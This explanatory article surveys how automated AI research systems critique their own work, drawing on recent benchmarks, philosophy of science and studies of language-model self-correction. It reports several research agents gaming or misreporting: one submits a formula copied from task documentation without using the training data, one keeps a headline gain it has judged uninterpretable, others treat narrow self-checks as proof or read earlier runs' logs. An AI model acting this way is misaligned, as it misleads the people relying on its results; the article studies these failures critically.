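# How Automated Research Systems Criticise Their Own Methods and Conclusions

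## What is self-critique in an automated research system?

An automated research system is an AI system that carries out one or more stages of scientific research and chooses its own next steps within them. Some only propose hypotheses or search the literature, while others go from an open question to a finished paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines these systems by who chooses the next action, so a system that a person prompts through every step does not count. Self-critique is an automated research system's assessment of its own methods, assumptions or conclusions, whether or not anything changes as a result.

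Laboratories already delegate much of their research in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in mid-August the company used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, although people still set the priorities and stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, twice the share in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*.

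### From a question to a reviewed paper

Current systems are built around a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. The model cannot run an experiment by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tools, adds the results to the conversation and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that takes actions and receives their results in such a loop is called an agent.

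Scaffolds can also divide the work into roles. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe Albert, a deliberately simple system they built at the British funding agency ARIA. An Explorer makes baseline observations. A Theorist proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them, and a Director picks the hypothesis most worth testing. A Technician then runs the experiment and is instructed not to devise its own plan. When the log grows too long for the model to read at once, a Chronicler compresses the older part into a knowledge base. Rowstron and Chadha separated the roles partly so that they could trace a failure to a bad hypothesis, a poor choice of experiment, weak execution or information lost in compression.

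The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, covers the whole sequence for machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. The system first builds an archive of ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, then searches the literature and discards any idea too close to existing work. Next it writes code for a baseline, the reference method that a new one has to beat, and tunes its settings. It then runs the planned experiments, followed by ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The version that writes its own code from scratch tries many variants in parallel branches and carries the best-performing one into the next stage. Because a bug can raise a score, this rule can favour faulty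 code. The system takes notes after each experiment and writes the paper section by section from those notes and its plots. An automated reviewer then produces five reviews and a final verdict.

One paper from this process scored above the average acceptance threshold at a 2025 machine-learning workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The team had hand-picked the three papers it submitted, and the other two fell short. Yamada and colleagues list common faults in the system's papers, including incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in the experimental code and inaccurate citations. Self-critique would have to catch faults like these. The formal review comes last, but criticism can begin earlier. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) also mentions models that critique and debug the code and check the figures.

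A run produces a trajectory and a set of artifacts. The trajectory records every action, tool result and intermediate output, and the artifacts are the code, logs, data and report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of scaffold and model. The resulting 800 trajectories averaged 92 steps each. Every run went through planning, retrieval, execution, analysis and writing, and ended with the agent reviewing its own report.

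### A gain over a broken baseline

One of those runs shows how much there is to question in a short piece of research. The agent had to test whether a lightweight, interpretable model could forecast the energy load of heating and cooling systems better than a deep neural network. It downloaded a real dataset and split it strictly in time order, so that no future information leaked into training. It then trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, and two generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate effect for each input so that a person can see what each input contributes. Its headline result was that the slimmer GAM beat the LSTM by 22.4%.

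The LSTM, however, had an R² of 0.076. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent had noted that values above 0.6 are typical for this problem, so a network that scores 0.076 was almost certainly configured or trained incorrectly.

There are four things that a system could question here:

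- An output: is this number right? It is. The 22.4% is exact arithmetic on the measured errors.
- A method: does this experiment test the hypothesis? It does not, despite the careful data split, because a contest with a network that learned almost nothing cannot show how GAMs compare with deep networks.
- An assumption: is the baseline sound? The R² of 0.076 is strong evidence that it is not.
- A conclusion: does it follow? The margin supports the claim that the LSTM is broken. It leaves open whether the GAM is any good.

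Outputs are the easiest to check, since a critic (the model or agent that assesses the work) can often recompute them. But a correct output can come from a worthless method. In another run that Fei and colleagues examined, the task was to learn from example data how to solve a family of differential equations. The agent found the exact solution to one of the equations in the task's documentation and submitted that formula without ever reading the training data. Its error was near zero, so a critic that looked only at the error would have passed it.

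Assumptions are harder to critique because the agent may never write them down. A typical report doesn't state that the baseline trained properly, so a critic has to think to ask whether it did, and then know what values a properly trained baseline would produce. A good critic also works out which claims depend on the doubtful assumption. If the LSTM is broken, its comparison with the GAM is invalid, but the GAM's own measured error still stands, so the critic should withdraw only the comparison.

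### Finding a flaw, revising a belief, changing the work

The agent in the forecasting run found the fault. In its self-review, it wrote that the central claim rested on a baseline that was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have fixed this with little effort by retraining the LSTM or by adding the comparison it had recommended in the same review, a forecast that repeats the last observed value. It did neither, and left the 22.4% in the opening of the abstract. Other agents in the benchmark often failed in the same way.

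Finding a flaw is a separate ability from revising a belief and from changing the work. Belief revision is a change in what the system holds true, or how confidently, because of new evidence. Changing the work means repairing the experiment, running another or withdrawing the claim. Any of the three can occur without the others. A sound experiment may refute a hypothesis, so the system should revise its belief even though nobody made a mistake. An agent may change its work for a bad reason, such as switching to a metric on which its favoured method wins. In the forecasting run, it is hard to tell what the agent believed, because it retracts in the review what it asserted in the abstract. A test of belief therefore has to specify in advance which statement counts, usually the final answer.

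Researchers can test whether a critic finds flaws by planting known errors in a piece of work beforehand. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts. Researchers can then measure recall, the share of the real errors that the critic finds, and precision, the share of its objections that are right. If a document has five errors and a critic raises 20 objections, four of which correctly identify different errors, its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. A reader would have to sift through 16 false alarms. In the forecasting example, a tester could take a working LSTM, set its learning rate far too high and see whether the critic objects. The tester knows which errors were planted, but mistakes inserted by hand may not resemble the ones a system makes itself. An objection that matches no planted error may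 also be correct if the original work had faults of its own.

Testing whether an agent revises its beliefs requires changing the evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) run the same agent on several versions of the same data files. They decide beforehand which statistic settles the question, such as which cell type has the highest average activity for a given gene. Some edits only reorder or rename things, and the agent should keep its answer. Others remove the evidence, and the agent should change its answer or warn that the data are insufficient to answer the question. Others reverse the evidence, and the agent should switch to the answer that the data now support.

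All this work is needed because a single run cannot show whether the evidence affected the answer. Zhang and Li prove this by imagining, for any trajectory and answer on the original data, two agents that produce exactly these, only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. Any score computed from the original run alone must be the same for both agents, because its inputs are identical.

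In one run, Zhang and Li asked the agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the correct answer, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the answer received full marks on the benchmark. The answer is biologically correct, and elimination is a reasonable way to handle a multiple-choice question, but the supplied data don't support it. Zhang and Li call this behaviour "noticing without acting". Their test requires questions that a fixed statistic can decide, so they could use only 18 of the benchmark's 193 questions.

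Ríos-García and colleagues instead look for belief revision in the agent's trajectory. They label steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depend on one another. A hypothesis that fails a test and then changes appears as a loop. This method works for open-ended research, where nobody could prepare a reversed dataset. However, the labels come from a language model that was also one of the models under study, and they can only capture what the agent put into words.

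Finding out whether a critique changed the work requires an audit of the whole trajectory. Fei and colleagues had experts read complete runs and record the failures, then built a judging agent to do the same for all 800. The judge can open the code, logs and data as well as the report, and must support each fault with checkable evidence, such as a line in a log or an exact number. On 50 runs that the experts had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the transcript, in one pass, reached 0.53. Much of the difference came from faults that the transcript-only model missed, which makes sense if finding a fault requires comparing the report with the files. Fei and colleagues report only overall agreement, so the error in the count for any single kind of failure is unknown.

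Manual audits are slower but can trace a mistake through a run. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, manually reviewed the trajectories of 64 of its 105 submissions. One recurring problem was lenient self-verification, in which an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met much broader requirements. One agent kept relying on its own checker in later reviews without confirming that the checker covered the original plan, and left required experiments undone. A planted-error test would probably miss this because the agent's mistake was an omission.

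### Explicit records in DENDRAL and Adam

Earlier research systems were much easier to audit. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg, Carl Djerassi and others developed DENDRAL from the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the masses of a molecule's fragments. Ríos-García and colleagues recount that DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that did not match. Its knowledge of chemistry was written as explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference.

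The robot scientist Adam could also run laboratory experiments. It searched for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes in yeast, whose reactions biologists believed took place in the cell but whose genes nobody had identified. It derived candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism and from gene databases, as *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains, and then grew yeast strains to test them. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011), in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level. They recorded the investigation in formal logic as 9,312 units of research, in a tree ten levels deep. A path through the tree runs from the whole investigation to the study of one enzyme, then one gene, then a trial with one compound, and down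 to a single replicate with more than 300 observations. Anyone who doubted a result could query the record to check, for instance, whether two strains had grown under the same conditions.

This was feasible because Adam worked on a narrow range of questions with a fixed vocabulary. An agent built on a language model can take on almost any question, but its hypotheses are sentences scattered through a trajectory. Zhang and Li caution that the reasoning it writes out may not be what produced its answer. Outsiders often cannot see the trajectory at all. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

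*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tries to restore some of Adam's explicitness with a protocol that requires an agent to state its initial confidence in each hypothesis and tie every later change to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that planned its own work without the protocol spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. It may still have changed course in response to its results, but a reader of its trajectory would struggle to tell which result caused the change.

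## What would a system need in order to question its own methods and assumptions?

When an experiment does not produce the predicted effect, a research system has to work out why. The hypothesis may be false, the code may contain a bug, or the data may be mislabelled. Philosophers and statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone automated research, and most of what a system needs to criticise itself follows from their answers.

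### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of the problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also rely on theories about their instruments and many other things they take for granted. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these other premises is false, but the result does not identify which.

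Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many physicists concluded that light was not made of projectiles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the system as a whole, which included assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. Anyone determined to keep the projectiles could have changed those assumptions instead.

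*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. It claimed that we can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if we change enough of our other beliefs, and that even the laws of logic can be revised. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that such theses are either true but harmless or dramatic and false. A research system needs only the modest version, that one negative result does not establish which method or assumption is at fault. The system can still collect more evidence about each one.

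Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. A system that runs its experiments on a computer is often closer to the watchmaker, because it can run one part of its code alone on an input whose correct output it knows. A positive control similarly checks an experiment against a known answer. The researcher runs the experiment on a case where the effect is certainly present, which a working experiment should detect.

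### A negative result and a positive control

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to its hypothesis, H, and 0.8 to the assumption that its code is correct, and treats the two as independent. The experiment has a 0.9 chance of a positive result if both hold, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The result is negative.

There are four possible situations. The probability that H is true and the code is correct is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A negative result then has a probability of 0.1, so the joint probability of all three is 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056. In the other three situations, a negative result has a probability of 0.9. The system then runs a positive control, which passes with probability 0.95 if the code is correct and 0.1 if it is not. The last two columns show the negative-result column multiplied by the probability of a pass or a failure.

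| H | Code | Before the experiment | Negative result | Negative, control passes | Negative, control fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | 0.56 | 0.0560 | 0.0532 | 0.0028 |
| True | Broken | 0.14 | 0.1260 | 0.0126 | 0.1134 |
| False | Correct | 0.24 | 0.2160 | 0.2052 | 0.0108 |
| False | Broken | 0.06 | 0.0540 | 0.0054 | 0.0486 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.4520 | 0.2764 | 0.1756 |
| Probability of H | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
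| Probability that the code is correct | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The new probability of H is the sum of the two rows in which H is true, divided by the column total. After the negative result this is (0.056 + 0.126) / 0.452 = 0.40. The same calculation for the code gives (0.056 + 0.216) / 0.452 = 0.60. The probability that both hold drops much further, from 0.56 to 0.12. The result is strong evidence against the pair and much weaker evidence against either one, which illustrates Duhem's point numerically.

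If the control passes, the probability of H falls to (0.0532 + 0.0126) / 0.2764 = 0.24. If it fails, the probability rises to (0.0028 + 0.1134) / 0.1756 = 0.66. The control does not test H, but it affects how much weight the earlier negative result deserves, because that result is informative if the code works and has almost no bearing on H if the code is broken. This is why a failed control returns the probability nearly to its original 0.7.

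These answers depend on the starting probabilities. A system that began 99% sure of H would still be 97% sure after the negative result, and its trust in the code would fall to 32%. Even after the control passed, it would be 93% sure of H and would attribute the negative result mainly to bad luck. The arithmetic is valid, so only the initial 99% is open to criticism. Duhem warned that vanity makes physicists too lenient towards their own theoretical systems and too harsh towards other people's.

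The system also can't use the calculation to trace a failure to an assumption that nobody listed. Suppose the labels in the real dataset are wrong and the control uses synthetic data. The control would pass, and the system would lower H to 0.24 because of a fault in the data.

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

A positive control is useful only if broken code usually fails it. If broken code passed 90% of the time instead of 10%, a pass would move H only from 0.403 to 0.396. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property of tests severity and has built an account of evidence around it. Her *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) defines severity as the probability that a test would have found evidence against a claim if the claim were false. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* splits the definition into two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis,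 and the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well if the hypothesis were false.

The 22.4% margin in the forecasting run meets the first condition but not the second, because even a mediocre model would probably have beaten the broken network.

Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) describes a model that Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins built at Duke University to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. Over 100 patients signed up for the chance to join trials that relied on it. Developers check such a model on samples that they did not use to build it. A student at Duke objected that the team had kept only the samples that fitted best and had removed over half of the original ones. A check on samples chosen this way could hardly fail. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the samples for building the model separate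 from those for checking it, the predictions were no better than chance.

Mayo separates how probable a claim is from how well an experiment has tested it. This distinction applies well to language models, which bring a lot of prior knowledge to an experiment. The agent that chose PECAM1 even though its dataset no longer contained that gene gave an answer that was probable but not tested against its data.

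*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that, as the sample grows, severity converges only if the threshold for passing depends on the sample size, so a developer cannot reduce severity to a single cut-off set once.

A positive control can reveal code that misses real effects, but a system also needs a negative control to catch faults that create false ones. A negative control is a run on a case where the effect is certainly absent. Mayo recounts an early example by the philosopher C. S. Peirce. A chemist named Playfair had found a formula connecting the specific gravities of elements with their atomic weights, although he had to adjust it afterwards in half the cases. Peirce paired the specific gravity of each element with the atomic weight of another, chosen arbitrarily, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had. The formula might still have been true, but Playfair would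 have found support for it with this method even if it was false.

An agent can check its own method by shuffling the labels in its dataset and repeating the analysis. Its model should then do no better than chance. If the model still scores well, information about the answers is probably leaking into the inputs or the scoring. The agent has to repeat every step, including any selection of variables, because a leak may occur before the final test.

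### More analyses than the report mentions

A test that would be severe on its own is no longer severe if the researcher runs many tests and reports only the best result. Statisticians usually summarise a test with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Someone who guesses whether the milk or the tea was poured first has a 40% chance of getting at least 9 of 16 cups right, so nine correct answers have a p-value of 0.40 and are poor evidence that the person can tell the difference. By convention, many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

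At this 5% level, each test of a non-existent effect has a 95% chance of correctly giving a negative result. With 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them are negative is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A simple correction, which requires an honest count of the tests, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of 0.0025 and brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%.

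Researchers can run many tests without noticing. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated studies in which there was no effect and let an imaginary researcher make four common choices:

- use either of two outcome measures, or their average
- add 10 observations per group if the first 20 do not give a significant result
- control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender
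- drop one of three experimental conditions.

Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another song. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. Every number was accurate, but the first write-up left out the choices that produced this absurd result.

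Simmons and colleagues found that researchers in about 30 psychology articles used different rules for excluding reaction times as "too fast", including cut-offs anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Any of these rules might be defensible, so a researcher who wants a significant result will tend to find good reasons for the one that gives it. Simmons and colleagues do not blame this on dishonesty. An agent whose instructions or training reward positive findings is under similar pressure, whatever its motives.

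Their main remedy is disclosure. Authors should decide when to stop collecting data before they start, and report that rule. They should list every variable and condition. If they exclude observations or add control variables, they should also report the results without those changes. They should collect at least 20 observations per group or justify a smaller number. A research system can do most of this automatically because its trajectory contains every analysis it ran, whereas a human's discarded analyses often leave no record.

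Some researchers preregister, which means publishing the analysis plan before they see the data. Rubin (2025) argues that this does not improve the evaluation of severity, because severity is a property of a particular test, result and inference, and the researcher need not have chosen that inference in advance. Preregistration does make undisclosed changes easier to spot, but it does not strengthen a weak comparison.

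Many research systems are also built to select among candidates. The AI Scientist, for example, carries its best-performing variant into the next stage. Rowstron and Chadha describe a task in which their system, Albert, had to find a good alloy from noisy measurements. The alloy that appears best may simply have had a lucky reading. Measuring it again can expose the luck, because the new reading played no part in choosing that alloy.

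### Explanations that nobody has proposed

To run a severe test, a system has to know what it would see if the claim were false, and this depends on what else might be true. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued that scientists should develop several explanations from the start. He wrote that someone with only one explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. They notice the facts that fit and neglect the others, until the theory seems overwhelmingly established. Developing several hypotheses gives them less reason to favour any one.

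Chamberlin had another reason, that several explanations may be true together, and it would hold even for a researcher without feelings. A researcher who looks for a single cause may stop after finding one. Geologists, for example, were arguing over whether rivers, glaciers or the sinking of the earth's crust had formed the basins of the Great Lakes. Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed and that the real task was to measure each one's share.

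A developer can require a system to propose several hypotheses, as Albert's Theorist must, but the correct one may still be missing. Duhem saw this problem in Foucault's experiment on light. François Arago had assumed that light must be either a body or a wave in a medium, so that evidence against one would prove the other. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could be an electrical disturbance instead. Duhem concluded that physicists can never be sure they have considered every possible hypothesis.

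The worked example has the same difficulty in its "H is false" row, which covers every rival to H, including those nobody has imagined. The calculation gives all these rivals the same chance of producing a negative result, but a real rival might predict a positive one.

Albert's own results show gaps of this kind. Rowstron and Chadha tested it in simulated worlds with about five hidden rules each, chosen to conflict with ordinary science. The ecology, physics and genetics worlds had some rules that no model discovered, although Gemini 3.5 Flash discovered every causal relationship in the causal world. They published these results in June 2026, and newer models may do better. A model might also miss a rule because it chose a bad experiment, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it failed to think of the right hypothesis.

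### Criticism from other points of view

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that criticism of scientists' assumptions has to come from people with other points of view. The data may be correlations while the hypothesis is about causes, so a scientist needs a background assumption to connect them. With different assumptions, the same data can support different hypotheses. The members of a group may not notice an assumption they all share.

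Besides disagreement, Longino requires public places for criticism, shared standards to judge it by, and equality of intellectual authority, which means that nobody may win by power or by excluding dissenters. She also requires "uptake", which means that the community's beliefs have to change in response to criticism. An automated reviewer whose comments nobody has to answer would fail this last condition, however good the comments were.

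Longino claimed in 1990 that applying scientific method requires at least two individuals "by its very nature" (quoted in Wray 1999, *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*). The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that her account collapses into relativism, because it gives inquirers no principled basis for judgement beyond what a community accepts. Wray replies that Longino does not define truth as acceptance and still expects accepted theories to fit the observations.

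A simpler problem with her stronger claim is that some checks need no second party. Mayo describes weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three showed a gain of four to five pounds. The scales still gave the right weight for three copies of her own one-pound book, so she concluded that she had really gained weight. The books were a positive control, and nobody had to disagree with her. One person can also do Peirce's arbitrary pairing alone.

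But Mayo could test the scales because she already suspected them. A control tests an assumption that somebody has identified, while Longino is mainly concerned with assumptions that nobody has noticed. Both can be right, since a system can check its code without a colleague but may still need one to point out that its outcome measure makes no sense. A second agent will help only if it has different assumptions, and two copies of one model may share the same ones.

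### The requirements

Together these arguments give six requirements for a system that can question its own work:

- Explicit assumptions. The system should record what each conclusion depends on, including the quality of its data, code and baselines. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper on the design of agents, would have it treat all prior knowledge as hypotheses to test, even a tool's documentation, which may be out of date.
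- Rival explanations. It should develop more than one and work out where their predictions differ. It should also consider whether several of them are true together.
- Tests that could fail. A result should enter the report only if a false claim would probably have produced a different one. Positive and negative controls help to establish this, as does a full count of the analyses.
- Some independence. Mayo's three scales are more convincing than one because they are unlikely to share a fault. Three runs of the same script on the same data share nearly all of them. In early tests of Albert, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, and Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs to keep them independent.
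- Calibrated confidence. Of the claims to which the system gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be true. Errors here misdirect the blame. In the worked example, a system that was 99% sure of its code would have lowered H to 0.22 straight after the negative result, without running a control. Scoring can discourage calibration too: Albert's benchmark does not deduct points for false rules, so a system loses nothing by adding a few guesses.
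- The power to change the report. The student's warning at Duke did not stop the trials. A critic inside a research system needs the authority to order another experiment or withdraw a claim.

Developers can write much of this into software. A scaffold can stop the agent from continuing until it has listed its assumptions and proposed at least three hypotheses. It can run the controls, count the analyses, separate the logs and hold back a report while a serious objection remains unresolved. It can also compare the agent's past confidence with how often it was right. Some programs attribute a failed experiment to a cause, and researchers can measure whether an agent then revises its beliefs correctly.

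However, software cannot ensure that the lists contain the right entries. If a rule demands three hypotheses, an agent can satisfy it with three poor ones. A rule that every baseline must reach its usual accuracy would have caught the broken network in the forecasting run, but someone would have had to think of broken baselines before writing it. Wang and colleagues add that feedback from the environment cannot correct faults in the agent's own reasoning, such as repeating the same action or drifting from the task. A monitor can look for such faults if its designers anticipated them.

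No fixed rule determines which assumption to give up. Duhem left the choice to "good sense", because a scientist can keep patching a failing theory without breaking any rule of logic. The assumption at fault may be one that nobody would think to list. Duhem noted that for thousands of years scientists were certain that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium, and surveyors and carpenters used light to decide what counted as straight. When Francesco Grimaldi observed light bending around obstacles, physicists at first attributed this to some source of error, and optics advanced once they gave up the assumption.

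## Can a language model correct its own reasoning without outside help?

The simplest way to add self-critique to a research system is to have its language model answer a question, criticise its own answer and write a new one, without running code, looking anything up or consulting another model. Researchers have mostly tested this on problems with known answers, such as school mathematics, so that they can count how many wrong answers the model fixes and how many correct ones it spoils.

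### The loop of answer, criticism and revision

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave one model three prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second asks for feedback on that answer, and the third asks for a better version, given all the earlier answers and feedback. Feedback and revision alternate for up to four rounds. The prompts include examples of good feedback, which identifies a specific fault and proposes a remedy. In one case, the model wrote a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N. It then criticised the loop as slow, suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, and used it in the next version.

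This method raised the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the preference score for its dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%. Its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than five percentage points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

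*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to agents that can attempt a task several times. An evaluator scores each attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time, and the agent reads its latest reflections before it tries again. In a simulated house, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. Its reflection recorded which desk had the lamp, and the next attempt succeeded.

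The evaluator used different information in each kind of task:

- In the simulated house, a handwritten rule called for a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions.
- For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the answer with the correct one.
- For programming, it ran the code against up to six tests that the model had written itself.

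The programming results depended largely on the quality of the tests the model wrote for itself. On one set of Python problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. On another it fell from 80% to 77%, because 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first set. In Shinn and colleagues' experiment on 50 hard Rust problems, accuracy was 60% with no loop, 68% with tests and reflections, and 52% with reflections alone. Without tests, the model could not tell when a program already worked, so it kept editing and damaged some working programs.

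### When revision lowers accuracy

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers are correct at first. Revision fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. The new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and revision fixes 30% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones, it gains six correct answers and loses eight. Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78, even though the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one.

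Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when (1 − *a*)*f* = *ab*, or *f*/*b* = *a*/(1 − *a*). To improve, a model that starts at 80% accuracy has to fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it breaks right ones. At 95%, the ratio has to exceed 19. For fixed values of *f* and *b*, revision helps only if the initial accuracy is below *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 75% in this example. In practice, both rates vary with the model and the difficulty of the questions, so experimenters have to measure them each time.

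The formula also shows how an experiment can make self-correction look more effective than it is. If the experimenter stops the model from revising correct answers, *b* is zero and accuracy cannot fall. A poor first prompt lowers *a* and leaves more mistakes to fix.

### What remained without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that both problems affected early results. Some earlier experiments had used the known correct answers, called oracle labels, to end the loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with these labels and then without them, which left the model to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several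 facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with oracle labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the labels and fell without them. The GPT-4 samples were small, at 200 questions for the first two tests and 100 for HotpotQA, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. The same request helps when labels are used, because the model receives it only after choosing a wrong option.

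Rewording the feedback prompt did not make GPT-4-Turbo's revised answers on GSM8K more accurate than its first ones. The model scored 91.5% with its first answers. After two rounds of revision, it scored between 90% and 91% with each of three feedback prompts, including one that stated that the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

Huang and colleagues also repeated a task from *Self-Refine* in which the model writes a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. *Self-Refine* reported that revision raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%, but its first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt included 81.8%, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

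Revision also requires extra calls to the model, which could instead be used to sample more answers. GPT-3.5 reached 88.2% accuracy on GSM8K when it answered each question nine times and the most common answer was chosen. With the same number of responses, three copies of the model that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0%.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A revision may fail because the model did not find the mistake or because it could not fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words and keeping track of objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each piece for four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of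 the marking for the fifth.

GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the mistakes, giving the right location, or correctly reporting that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on its own reasoning. Asking about each step separately caught more of the mistakes but also raised more false alarms on sound reasoning, since each extra question is another chance for the model to report a mistake.

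To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model regenerated the faulty step up to eight times, until it got something different, and then continued from there. Depending on the task, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and broke 0% to 11% of the right ones. When the location was chosen at random, it fixed only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers. The repair method contained no criticism, so the model benefited from knowing where to start again.

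Even when a model is told exactly where its mistake is, its overall accuracy may not improve. On the object-tracking task, the method fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones, so it would lower accuracy for a model that starts above about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% figure is rough because it comes from three answers out of 45.

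A later experiment casts doubt on the division of self-correction into finding and repairing errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models mathematics problems and found that all of them did worse when given hints about the location of an error. This could differ from Tyen and colleagues' result because they removed the faulty step, whereas a model that receives a hint may still have to work out what to change. A Claude model in Li's experiment detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so a model can fix a mistake without identifying it, for instance by solving the problem again.

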